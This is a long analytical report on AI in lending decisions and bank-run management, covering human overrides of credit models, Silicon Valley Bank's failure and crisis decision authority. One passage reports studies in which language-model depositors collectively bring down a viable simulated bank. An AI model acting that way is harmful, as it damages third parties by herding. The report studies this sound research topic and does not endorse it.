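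The improvement was concentrated among private companies with no social media accounts. The model did just as well without the extra discretion for public companies and for private ones that used social media. A supplier that deals with a small customer every week may know things about it that are not in any database. The model probably already had enough information about better-documented companies.

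Discretion worsened payment by customers that several suppliers were competing for. The suppliers may have accepted this risk deliberately, since their total orders grew 68% more than the control group's. But the order data do not show which customers placed the extra orders.

These results cover only two months, and a payment even one day late counted as a default. The researchers also did not register in advance which types of customer they would compare, which makes a chance finding more likely. One of the researchers sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

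*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, examines actual loans at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the company's lending decisions alone until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation based on more than 20,000 variables, and a randomly assigned officer has made the final decision after meeting the applicant online for about 30 minutes.

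The researchers examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. Officers lent more than the AI recommended (162,000 yuan on average, compared with 127,000), charged less interest and gave borrowers longer to repay. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the AI's recommendations. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

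Officers had to write down the reasons for each decision, so the researchers could compare loans by what the officer had learned and by the conditions in which the officer worked. Across all loans, officers added an average of about 210 yuan of profit for every 100,000 yuan borrowed. The table converts the study's results into the same unit and shows how much more or less officers added when a particular feature was present:

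| Feature of the loan or the decision | Difference in added profit per 100,000 yuan |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +460 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +440 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +370 |
| An existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +220 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | +220 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −230 |
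| Officer approved the loan just before or after a public holiday | −380 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −480 |
| Application came through a colleague in a remote region | −600 |
| Officer was behind colleagues' usual pace that day | −700 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1,000 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1,470 |

The top five rows concern soft information. For example, one officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that had since finished. A model given only the debt figures would have treated the increase as a warning sign.

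The estimate of the AI's profit depends on assumptions, because nobody knows what would have happened if the company had lent on the AI's terms. The researchers assumed that customers would have borrowed less, in proportion to the AI's lower limits, and defaulted just as often. For loans the AI had rejected, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at its average interest rate.

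Most of the officers' advantage came from lending larger amounts. Loans the AI had rejected earned less than loans both the AI and the officer approved. After the researchers accounted for the amount, interest rate and term, overriding a rejection had no clear effect. The study is therefore better evidence for letting officers adjust the terms of a loan than for letting them overturn rejections. It also cannot show how many good borrowers the officers turned away, because privacy law prevented the company from keeping records of rejected applications.

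### Incentives, complexity and fatigue

When a large US car-loan company introduced automated underwriting in 2013, it randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either the new system or its human underwriters. About 140,000 became loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) found that the automated loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans and 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. Part of the extra profit came at borrowers' expense, through interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher. The underwriters made their own decisions, so the experiment did not test how well people review an AI's recommendations.

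The study shows how incentives can distort human judgement. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk loans above 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters were competing with other lenders, so they had a reason to keep risky loans just below that limit, where they could offer a lower rate. Among loans just below the limit, roughly 21% of those approved by people had defaulted after three years, compared with 13% of those approved automatically.

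The Chinese lender put pressure on its officers by displaying everyone's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had fallen behind added less profit, as the table shows. In July 2024, the company began to give the default rate of an officer's past loans the same weight as the number of new approvals. In the following six months, information about family support and business prospects added more profit, and shared home provinces no longer had a clear negative effect. But falling behind colleagues, distrust of the AI and fatigue reduced profit more than before. The company also separated loan approval from sales around the same time, so the new weighting may not explain all of these changes.

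The largest negative figure in the table is for borrowers with several loans. Chen and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion, because officers changed the AI's recommendations even though the AI is better at combining many figures. Jansen's team similarly found that automation had its greatest advantage on loans whose outcomes were hardest to predict. This seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues' finding that lenders did best with the customers they knew least about.

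One explanation is that cases can be difficult for different reasons. Software handles cases well when the difficulty is that many recorded facts interact, as with a borrower who has six loans, two incomes and an old bankruptcy. When the important facts are not on record, as with a new bakery that has one year of accounts, a person may be able to find them by asking. The car-loan underwriters received applications through dealers, so they probably had little chance to learn anything that was not in the file.

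Chen and colleagues also treat requests for documents the AI has already processed as a sign of aversion. That is a weak reason to discourage them, since a reviewer can find an AI's reading errors only by checking the documents. The link between these requests and lower profit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the features together.

### Showing reviewers the AI's reasons

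Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, ran a field experiment to test whether explanations help people choose which recommendations to override. Some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Lu described the results in the university's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*.

Evaluators who saw the model's reasons did not override it much more often, but their overrides were more accurate. They tended to override when the reasons seemed inconsistent with the recommendation, as when a model recommends refusing a loan but lists mostly favourable factors. As a result, they rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more who later defaulted. Lu also found that evaluators who disagreed with the model too often made worse decisions. He gave no figures in the interview, so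 the size of the benefit is unclear.

However, *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment also saw how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, but they earned no more than those without AI.

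The difference may depend on whether the reviewer can check the explanation. A loan officer can easily compare "two missed payments in March" with a bank statement. If the statement shows that both payments arrived on time, the officer has a specific reason to override. A contribution of "−0.31 for payment behaviour" doesn't identify a payment to check. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had no documents to consult, so they could hardly have recognised a bad explanation.

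Reviewers also need to know what kind of system they are using. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes interviews with bank staff, some of whom did not know whether their bank's system used AI or followed fixed rules. The institute warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

### What an override is worth

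Errors in lending do not all cost the same, so a bank has to judge overrides by their financial result. Suppose a repaid loan of €100 earns €5 and a default loses €60. The calculation used earlier for the lending threshold then gives an average profit of 5 − 65p at a default rate of p. Overriding a rejection therefore makes money on average only if fewer than 7.7% (5 ÷ 65) of the borrowers selected in this way default. (The threshold was 9.1% in the earlier example because a repaid loan earned slightly more.)

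Suppose a bank earns €5 on each loan that is repaid and loses €60 on each default, and its AI rejects a group of applicants because it correctly predicts that 12% of them would default. If a loan officer overrides the AI and approves 200 of these applicants at random, on average 24 will default and the bank will lose €560. If interviews help the officer choose 200 of whom only ten default, the bank will earn €350. The overrides are profitable as long as no more than 15 of the 200 default.

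How good the officer's judgement must be depends on how risky the rejected group is. Suppose the officer approves a share a of the applicants who would repay and a share b of those who would default. The overrides break even when a ÷ b = 12p ÷ (1 − p), where 12 is the loss on a default divided by the gain on a repaid loan:

| True default rate of the rejected group | Average result of a random override, per €100 | How many times likelier the officer must be to approve a good applicant than a bad one |
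|---|---|---|
| 10% | −€1.50 | 1.3 |
| 12% | −€2.80 | 1.6 |
| 20% | −€8.00 | 3.0 |
| 30% | −€14.50 | 5.1 |
| 40% | −€21.00 | 8.0 |

Just above the threshold, a reviewer needs only modest skill to make overrides profitable, but few people could reliably pick the good borrowers from a group in which 40% default. The table assumes that the AI is right about the group's overall default rate. If it is wrong, even unskilled overrides can be profitable. The 500 misjudged applicants described earlier had a true default rate of only 6%, so overriding their rejections at random would earn €1.10 per €100 lent on average.

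The result also depends on how much the bank recovers after a default. If the bank lost only €10 on a default, the break-even rate would rise to 33%. The Chinese lender usually recovers at least the amount it lent, partly because its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business partners to shame the borrower into paying. Its officers can therefore approve many borrowers who would lose other banks money, so its 61% figure is not a suitable target for those banks.

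The officer's time costs money too. On a loan of €10,000, the same terms give a profit of €500 or a loss of €6,000. If an interview costs €40 and the officer approves one in five of the applicants interviewed, each approved loan has to cover €200 of interview costs. This lowers the break-even default rate from 7.7% to 4.6%.

An officer can also refuse a loan that the AI recommends. Refusing 100 such loans benefits the bank only if at least eight of the applicants would have defaulted. To estimate how many would default, the bank could approve a random share of the recommended loans that the officer wants to refuse.

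Even for approved loans, a bank needs many results to judge one officer. If ten of an officer's 200 overrides default, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2.4% to 9%, a range that includes the break-even point. With 40 defaults in 800 overrides, the range narrows to about 3.6% to 6.7%, and the bank can be fairly confident that the officer adds value. The officers in Chen and colleagues' study each made about 470 overrides a year, so reaching 800 would take more than a year and a half. Most banks would have to judge a whole team, or one type of override, instead of individual officers.

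### Which cases go to a person

German banks often use a traffic-light system, according to HIIG. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow means a risk analyst makes the final decision. The institute says most of these systems still follow fixed rules. The arrangement saves work, but analysts do not normally see the red cases, which would include the 500 misjudged applicants.

Front-desk staff can sometimes help with such cases. One adviser told the institute that he would not have expected parents on parental leave to qualify for a mortgage, but a caseworker told him to process their application manually. A standard rule might not account for the fact that their drop in income was temporary. A bank can formalise this by letting staff refer any red case to an analyst if they can name a specific fact that the system lacks. This requirement prevents staff from referring every disappointed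 customer.

Many proposals send a case to a person when the model is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two versions of this approach. With selective abstention, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the loan officer decides without it. With selective friction, the officer sees the prediction together with a warning. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the model gives both outcomes a 50% chance.

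That measure needs adapting for most loans. With a break-even default rate of 7.7%, an applicant with an 8% chance of default is a very close call, even though the predicted chance of repayment is 92%. A rule that flagged predictions between 30% and 70% would miss this applicant and send officers the groups in which they would find it hardest to pick good borrowers. A bank should measure how close a prediction is to its own lending threshold, and separately flag applicants who resemble few of its past borrowers.

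Flagging uncertain predictions can treat groups unequally, whether the system warns the loan officer or withholds the prediction. Sargeant and colleagues point out that lenders often have less data on groups they have served poorly, so the model is more often uncertain about their members. Those applicants may wait longer, and the decision may depend more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues think a warning is legally safer than withholding the prediction under UK law, but they say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. A bank that uses warnings should compare waiting times and approval rates between groups.

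The field studies suggest prioritizing cases where a person can obtain a missing fact, such as those involving a new business with few records, an unexplained lawsuit or a recent change in income. Files with many loans but complete records are a poorer use of an officer's time unless the amount is large. The bank should also send reviewers a few randomly chosen cases, both green and red, as with below-threshold testing.

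### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A loan officer who sees the AI's recommendation to reject an application before reading the file may look for reasons to reject it. To prevent this, the bank can have the officer record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation and a final decision afterward. Recording both decisions also lets the bank measure over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI separately.

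Old loans with known outcomes are suitable for such a test. Suppose an officer reviews 200 of them, and the AI is wrong about 40:

| | AI wrong (40 files) | AI right (160 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's first decision wrong | 12 | 50 |
| Officer's final decision wrong | 22 | 30 |

The officer alone makes 62 errors, the AI alone makes 40, and the two together make 52. The AI's advice helps the officer, but the bank would make fewer errors using the AI alone. The officer gave up a correct decision after seeing the AI's wrong answer in ten files, which is over-reliance, and kept a wrong decision although the AI was right in 30 files, which is under-reliance. Because under-reliance is the bigger problem, training on the dangers of trusting AI could make the results worse.

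The test can use only approved loans, since the bank has no outcomes for the others. It also leaves out the soft information that makes officers useful, because an officer can't interview a borrower from three years ago.

Using this procedure for every application would also use up much of the time the AI saves, and officers may defend their first answer out of pride. The field studies do not show whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks, because in Costello and colleagues' experiment the slider started at the model's recommendation, and the Chinese loan officers received the AI's report before they met the applicant. A bank could begin by using the procedure for its largest loans and a random sample of the others, and compare the results with those from its usual process.

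### Planted errors

A bank can also test reviewers during their normal work by adding cases with recommendations it knows are wrong. For example, it can take a completed file, change the recommendation from "reject" to "approve", and put the file back in the queue. The software must stop these cases from reaching customers.

If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If a team of five catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The bank also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, because an officer who rejects every recommendation would catch every planted error.

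The planted errors need to resemble real ones. A misplaced decimal point is easier to spot than a missing contract amendment, so a bank that plants only errors of the first kind will overestimate how well its reviewers catch mistakes. It will also do so if planted errors are much more common than real ones, because reviewers who find a mistake in every twentieth file will keep looking, but they may stop if they see 500 correct files in a row.

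Staff should know that the tests exist and how the bank uses the results. If a missed error counts against them and an unnecessary override does not, they will override more often to protect themselves. The results are more useful for deciding which errors software should catch and how many cases a person can review properly in a day than for judging individual staff.

### Reviewer workload

Suppose a bank sends 2,000 cases a day to five reviewers who each have 6.5 working hours. Together they have 1,950 minutes, or less than a minute for each case. In that time a reviewer can read the recommendation and click "approve", but can't check a bank statement or call the applicant.

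Loan reviewers with too many cases have to choose how to check them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four small workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists faced the same choice. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops concerned student tests, not loans, and were too small to show which approach catches the most errors.

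Faas's team also cite earlier work on what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. The five reviewers have the power to intervene, but one minute per case is too little time to learn enough to recognise an error.

The bank can hire more people or review fewer cases. To spend five minutes on each of the 2,000 cases, it would need 26 reviewers. With five reviewers, it could hold 40 half-hour interviews and make 150 five-minute checks a day. It could use the interviews for applicants just above the lending threshold whose files lack an important fact, and the checks for a random sample and for cases where models disagree.

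A fixed daily limit would keep reviews from getting shorter when applications increase. The Chinese officers added slightly less profit during their busiest hours, even though they met each applicant for about half an hour. If applications double, the bank can let the extra cases wait, bring in trained staff from other teams, or raise the threshold for sending a case to review.

On a normal day, this plan leaves 1,810 of the 2,000 cases without a human decision. The bank should record them as automated decisions, even if a reviewer could have opened any of the files.

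## AI advice when a bank is under stress

A bank that is losing deposits may have only hours to respond, and its figures will be incomplete. AI can help staff see what is happening and estimate how long the cash will last. But severe runs are rare, so banks have had few chances to find out whether such advice is reliable during one.

### How AI can help

Business customers of a mid-sized bank might normally withdraw about $200 million by 10 a.m. on a Thursday, give or take $40 million. If they withdraw $420 million by that time one Thursday, a model that forecasts withdrawals hour by hour will flag it immediately. A trigger based on the day's total might not go off until the afternoon.

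The model can also look for what the departing customers have in common. If 60 of the 80 largest withdrawals come from companies backed by the same three investors, a rumour is probably spreading within the group of companies those investors back. Staff can then check how much money the rest of the group still has on deposit.

The treasury team, which manages the bank's cash, has to forecast how long that cash will last. It adds the cash the bank has to the amount it can borrow, then subtracts the withdrawals and payments it expects in each hour. Software can repeat the calculation every few minutes for several rates of withdrawal. It can also set out the possible responses side by side, as in this invented example:

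| Response | Cash raised | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow from the central bank against bonds already pledged | $6 billion | 1 hour | Interest |
| Sell short-term government bonds | $4 billion | Same day | A small loss |
| Sell long-term bonds | $10 billion | 1 to 2 days | A $1 billion loss that becomes public |
| Sell new shares | $2 billion | Days or weeks | Customers learn that the bank needs capital |

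Staff can check the amounts and times, but the best response depends on the bank's goal. An AI system told to raise as much cash as possible within two days would recommend selling the long-term bonds, while one told to avoid losses would recommend borrowing. The treasurer, the finance chief and the head of lending may each prefer a different goal, so they have to agree on one before asking for a recommendation.

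The table also leaves out how customers will react. A bond sale that raises $10 billion makes the bank less safe if the news prompts customers to withdraw $15 billion.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023, after the fastest run on a large US bank up to that time. It relied on ordinary financial models rather than AI, but an AI system would have faced the same difficulties. The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, published a critical review of the failure that April.

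SVB served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large US banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Uninsured depositors can lose money if their bank fails, so they have a strong reason to withdraw it early.

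On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. Depositors took this as a sign of distress. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review compares the withdrawals that followed with two runs from 2008. The last column is calculated from its figures:

| Run | Withdrawals | Period | Average per day |
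|---|---|---|---|
| Wachovia, 2008 | About $10 billion | 8 days | $1.25 billion |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| SVB, 9 March 2023 | Over $40 billion | 1 day | Over $40 billion |
| SVB, expected for 10 March 2023 | Over $100 billion | 1 day | Over $100 billion |

The withdrawals of 9 March and those expected the next day came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

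### A forecast based on slower runs

A model trained on the two 2008 runs would have predicted that SVB would take about a month to lose $40 billion. SVB's own stress test, which estimated withdrawals in a hypothetical crisis, had a similar weakness. In November 2021, supervisors told the bank that the test's main scenario developed gradually instead of starting with a sudden shock. The test also failed to distinguish properly between types of depositor and compared SVB with banks that were too different from it.

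SVB introduced a new test in 2022, but it still assumed that a large part of the withdrawals would come between days 31 and 90. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) reports that supervisors thought the bank had too little evidence for this assumption. In the worst case, moving those withdrawals into the first 30 days would have added $27 billion to that period. Even this harsher version would have spread the withdrawals over a month, while the actual run took two days.

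More of SVB's own records would not have corrected the forecast, because even long records of ordinary years contain little information about rare events. During the bank's years of rapid growth, its customers were mostly depositing money. An AI model trained on those years could have learned how deposits rise and fall with venture capital investment, but it would have had no example of thousands of customers withdrawing their deposits at the same time.

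The bank knew who its customers were. Many were young companies with the same investors, and the Federal Reserve thinks these connections and social media helped depositors act together. A person who knew the industry could have asked what would happen if a few large investors told all their companies to leave on the same day. The forecast would then have started from that scenario, and nobody would have needed to estimate its probability.

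The effect of the bank's own announcement is even harder to model. Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that SVB's ineffective communication of its plan to raise capital, together with other events, led to the outflows. One of those events occurred the same day, when the parent company of Silvergate, a smaller bank, announced that Silvergate would wind down. Nobody can say how much of the run SVB would have suffered if it had worded its announcement differently or waited a week, so developers cannot train a model to predict the outflows that such an announcement would cause.

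### Managers who changed the assumptions

SVB's models did sometimes give unwelcome results, and managers responded by changing the assumptions. This happened with both interest-rate risk and liquidity risk.

The bank measured interest-rate risk by estimating how much the value of its assets minus its debts would fall if rates rose. The calculation depends on duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. Deposits also have a duration, because a bank benefits from rising rates for as long as customers leave their money in low-paying accounts. The bank has to assume how long customers will leave it there.

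A simplified bank with $100 billion of bonds and $90 billion of deposits shows how much the assumed duration of deposits matters. If the bonds have a duration of 6, they lose $6 billion when rates rise by one percentage point. If the deposits have an assumed duration of 2, the bank gains $1.8 billion on them, and its net loss is $4.2 billion. If managers raise the assumed duration to 4, the gain becomes $3.6 billion and the net loss falls to $2.4 billion. The reported risk drops by 43%, although the bank has the same bonds and customers.

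SVB had exceeded its own limit for interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it began assuming a longer duration for its deposits, a change the Federal Reserve calls poorly supported. The reported risk fell for a while, but then rates rose further, customers moved money into interest-bearing accounts, and the bank exceeded the limit again.

At the end of August 2022, SVB's liquidity stress test showed that the bank was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in the first 30 days of a crisis. Management called this an "operational" shortfall, meaning that the bank owned enough bonds but could not turn them into cash quickly. Supervisors accepted that description. In October, the bank changed its methods for two parts of the test. One change reduced the cash it appeared to need by about $8 billion, and the other by about $5 billion.

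Besides changing its assumptions, the bank increased its borrowing and tried to arrange more sources of cash. The Federal Reserve says the intent behind the October changes is unclear, but it objects to using such changes to get back within a limit. Its *Key Takeaways* criticises the bank for lowering its measured risks without fully dealing with the real ones.

A better forecasting model would not have prevented this. Managers can change the settings of an AI model too, and more settings give them more ways to get a reassuring result. Some changes are justified, so a more practical rule than a ban is to report results under both the old and new assumptions until someone independent of the treasury team has approved the change. On the August figures, SVB's directors would have seen a shortfall of about $18 billion next to one of about $5 billion, and could have asked what explained the difference.

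### When banks act alike

Errors in one bank's AI system mainly affect that bank. The danger is wider if many banks receive similar advice and act on it at the same time. Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, examine this danger with a game-theoretic model, in which each institution's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI worsens weaknesses the financial system already has, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of cash. AI systems process information faster than people, often learn from the same data, and can recognise when they would benefit from doing what everyone else is doing. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this to make crises faster and more severe, and they expect AI to be least reliable in a crisis.

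An example shows why common data matter. Suppose ten banks own the same bond. A bank that sells today loses 2% for certain. A bank that keeps the bond loses 10% if at least seven of the ten sell, and nothing otherwise. Selling is therefore the better choice for any bank that thinks the chance of a mass sale is above 20%.

If the ten banks use different models, their estimates might range from 13% to 31%, with an average of 22%. Six of the estimates are above 20%, so six banks sell and there is no mass sale. If they all use the same model and it gives 22%, all ten sell and cause the crash that the model had rated as unlikely.

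A shared model can also calm a market. If it gives 18%, nobody sells, whereas four of the ten banks might sell if they used different models with the same average. But a small change in the shared model's estimate can switch every bank from holding to selling. VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, a summary of a column, says AI could either calm or upset markets, depending partly on how severe the shock is and what objectives people give the AI systems.

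There are good reasons to doubt how far the argument applies to banks today. It rests on a theoretical model, which shows what follows from its assumptions but not how often they hold. The run on SVB was extremely fast even without AI. Banks with the same software can still get different advice because their customers and amounts of cash differ.

The people who receive the advice may also weaken the effect. Few firms in the UK survey described earlier let AI agents execute trades or start payments, so a person at most of these firms would still have to accept the advice. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment often ignored such advice, but executives with 20 minutes to decide might follow it much more closely.

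Customers could also act alike if they take advice from the same AI assistant. A finance director might ask it whether to move the company's deposits, and thousands of others might ask the same thing that morning. If it recommends caution to all of them, the bank could face a run even if it uses no AI itself.

### Simulated bank runs

Researchers have begun to study this possibility by having language models play the depositors. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor gave a probability that it would withdraw, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether it did. The bank paid withdrawals from cash first and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal left it weaker. The depositors could see the bank's overall finances from the previous round but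 could not communicate.

The bank failed in 77% of the 35 simulations, five for each of seven language models, although it could have survived if enough depositors had stayed. It failed every time with four of the models. In a related test, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a company, and the company defaulted in 83% of the simulations.

The simulations show that depositors using language models can bring down a viable bank by protecting themselves, even when the models have no instruction to cause harm. The percentages do not predict how often real banks would fail, because the researchers chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or collapse. All the depositors in each simulation used the same model, so the results cannot show whether a mixture of models would be safer.

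The researchers then let depositors form a coalition. Members had to give notice before withdrawing and could see how much money the coalition had committed. The failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. Coalitions worked best for the bank, while unpaid agreements organised by the borrower worked best for the company's loans. In both settings, success depended on many participants committing early, before withdrawals had built up. The simulation enforced every commitment perfectly, which a real bank could not count on.

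Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, tried to reproduce the events of March 2023. They simulated SVB, First Republic (which failed that May) and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, decided for each depositor whether to withdraw and whether to post a message that others could read. The researchers used real Twitter posts about SVB to set how messages spread.

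In the main simulation, SVB lost 30% of its deposits and First Republic 40%, and both failed. The regional bank lost 6% and survived. This matches the real order of events, but the researchers had built part of SVB's decline into the simulation and assumed that bad news would reach the regional bank at a fifth of its strength. The detailed results with language models also come from a single run.

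A more useful result concerns the links between banks. The researchers switched different links on and off and ran each combination 20 times:

| Links in the simulation | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News spreading from one bank to another | 5% |
| Contacts among each bank's own depositors | 5% |
| Depositors connected to both banks | 20% |
| Depositors connected to both banks, and contacts among each bank's own depositors | 65% |
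| All three | 85% |

The increase from 65% to 85% is only four runs out of 20 and could be due to chance. The increase from 20% to 65% is harder to attribute to chance. It suggests that a bank could badly misjudge its danger if it forecasts withdrawals only from its own accounts, which do not show how its customers are connected to those of a troubled competitor.

The researchers found much the same pattern when they replaced the language model with a simple formula, so the simulated links and bank rules seem to matter more than anything peculiar to AI. They also compared the model's choices with those of people in an earlier laboratory experiment. Both moved towards the safer bank as the danger grew, but the model's choices varied less. Danielsson and Uthemann worry about this uniformity, although one experiment with one small language model is weak evidence for it.

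### Testing the advice before a crisis

A bank can test its AI system by giving it the information that another bank had on the morning of a past run and seeing what it recommends. Staff need to change the names, dates and amounts, because language models' training data probably includes accounts of runs such as the one on Silicon Valley Bank. Otherwise the test may only measure whether the model can recall the outcome.

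The bank can then rerun the case with faster withdrawals. If the system recommends waiting when 5% of deposits leave in a day, it should change its advice at some point as the figure rises to 10%, 20% and 40%. Treasury staff can judge whether that point comes early enough. They can also reword the objective while keeping everything else the same, to see how easily the recommendation changes.

Tests at one bank cannot show whether several banks would act alike, because no bank can see its competitors' models. A supervisor could send the same scenario to ten banks, ask each what its AI system recommends, and add up the results. If every system recommends selling $3 billion of the same bond, the total is $30 billion, which the supervisor can compare with the amount the market normally trades in a day.

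This would catch only the similarities that the chosen scenario brings out, and banks might prepare their systems for the test. It would still provide direct evidence on a question that researchers have so far studied mainly with theory and simulations.

### The time budget

Good advice doesn't help a bank if it arrives too late to carry out. Suppose a bank has a $40 billion cash buffer and loses $4 billion an hour, so its cash lasts ten hours. Its withdrawal report arrives four hours late. The crisis committee then needs three hours to meet and decide to borrow from the central bank, and staff need another four to transfer bonds as collateral. The borrowed money arrives after 11 hours, an hour after the bank has run out of cash.

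The table compares ways to save time. The last column assumes that withdrawals start at $4 billion an hour and grow by 20% every hour, so the cash runs out after about six hours.

| Arrangement | Data | Decision | Collateral | Total | Cash left, steady withdrawals | Cash left, growing withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 4 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 11 hours | None | None |
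| AI drafts the committee's briefing | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | None | None |
| Collateral already at the central bank | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour | 8 hours | $8 billion | None |
| Collateral in place and hourly data | 1 hour | 3 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with authority given in advance | 1 hour | None | 1 hour | 2 hours | $32 billion | $31 billion |

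An AI-written briefing saves an hour in this example, which is not enough. The bank gains more by transferring the collateral months earlier and improving its data feed, neither of which requires AI. However, the bank then can't easily use the pledged bonds for other borrowing, and it has to pay for the faster data.

SVB had made few of these preparations. It had pledged little collateral to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility and had not tested borrowing from it in 2022. When the run came, it could not quickly move bonds from the institutions that held them. The Federal Reserve thinks that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly. If the $100 billion in withdrawals expected on 10 March had been spread evenly over eight hours, a $40 billion buffer would have lasted just over three hours. Only the fastest arrangement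 in the table would have delivered new money in time, and the bank would have needed at least $60 billion from it.

### Decisions that need authority in advance

A bank can work backwards from a fast bank run to find out which decisions cannot wait for a committee. If the cash would last three hours, the data arrive an hour late, and borrowing takes an hour, the bank has one hour to decide. A committee that needs three hours is too slow, so someone must already have permission to borrow.

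Speed alone does not justify this permission, because acting on a false alarm may be expensive. Borrowing $10 billion for one day at an extra 0.5% a year costs about $137,000, so a bank can afford to do it unnecessarily several times a year. Selling $10 billion of bonds at a 5% loss costs $500 million, which is more than a bank can afford to lose on even one false alarm.

A bank could authorize its treasurer in advance to move collateral, borrow up to a fixed amount and sell short-term government bonds up to a fixed loss. An AI system could recommend these steps and prepare the orders. Letting it place them as well would save a few minutes but increase the risk of acting on faulty data. If a broken feed reported every withdrawal twice, for example, a person might notice by comparing the total with the bank's cash balance. A bank might reasonably accept that risk for small overnight loans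 at night, when nobody senior is on duty.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks create facilities that lend automatically under conditions set in advance, because AI could make a crisis unfold too quickly for officials to meet first. But banks that count on these loans may keep less cash of their own, so the central bank would have to set terms strict enough to discourage this.

### Decisions that should stay with people

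Some urgent decisions, such as selling long-term bonds, are too consequential to hand over, even to a treasurer acting alone. Under US accounting rules, a bank can record bonds at their original cost if it intends to keep them until they mature. If it sells some, it generally has to record all the others at their market value. A sale that raises a few billion dollars could therefore reveal losses on the whole portfolio. Executives need to know how they will explain those losses before they approve the sale.

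A bank's public announcement works only if people trust it. Generative AI can draft one in seconds and suggest how a worried depositor might misread it, which might have helped SVB on 7 March. But large depositors will call with questions the announcement does not answer, and they will want to speak to someone who can make promises for the bank. A senior executive should decide what to say, and staff should have answers to these questions ready before the announcement.

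A bank that delays withdrawals or cuts a credit line it has agreed to provide may break its contracts, and delaying withdrawals may also convince other customers that the bank has failed. A model can calculate how much cash either step would save, but lawyers and supervisors have to decide whether the bank may take it.

Bank rescues depend on negotiation. After SVB failed, a group of banks placed $30 billion of uninsured deposits with First Republic to restore confidence. Each bank risked its own money, a commitment that an AI forecast could not have made for it. The deposits delayed First Republic's failure but did not prevent it. Fu and colleagues' simulations suggest that such commitments work best early in a run, so executives should agree beforehand whom they would call and what they could offer.

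These talks may have to begin on a Saturday night, so for each decision that stays with people, the bank needs a named deputy who can make it if the first person does not answer the phone.

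## Stopping an AI system and working without it

AI can advise a bank during a run, but it can also cause an emergency itself, for example if it blocks honest customers' payments or an agent sends money to the wrong accounts. The bank then has to notice the harm, limit it, stop the system and carry on without it. Afterwards it has to find everyone affected, correct the wrong decisions and restart the system safely.

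Suppose a simple rule picks out 10,000 outgoing payments a day for checking, and an AI system decides which of them to stop as possible fraud. It normally stops about 150 a day. Then the supplier updates the system, which starts to misread the records of customers the bank gained through a takeover and treats all those customers as new. It now stops 500 payments a day, and the extra 350 are all genuine.

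### Noticing harm while the system runs normally

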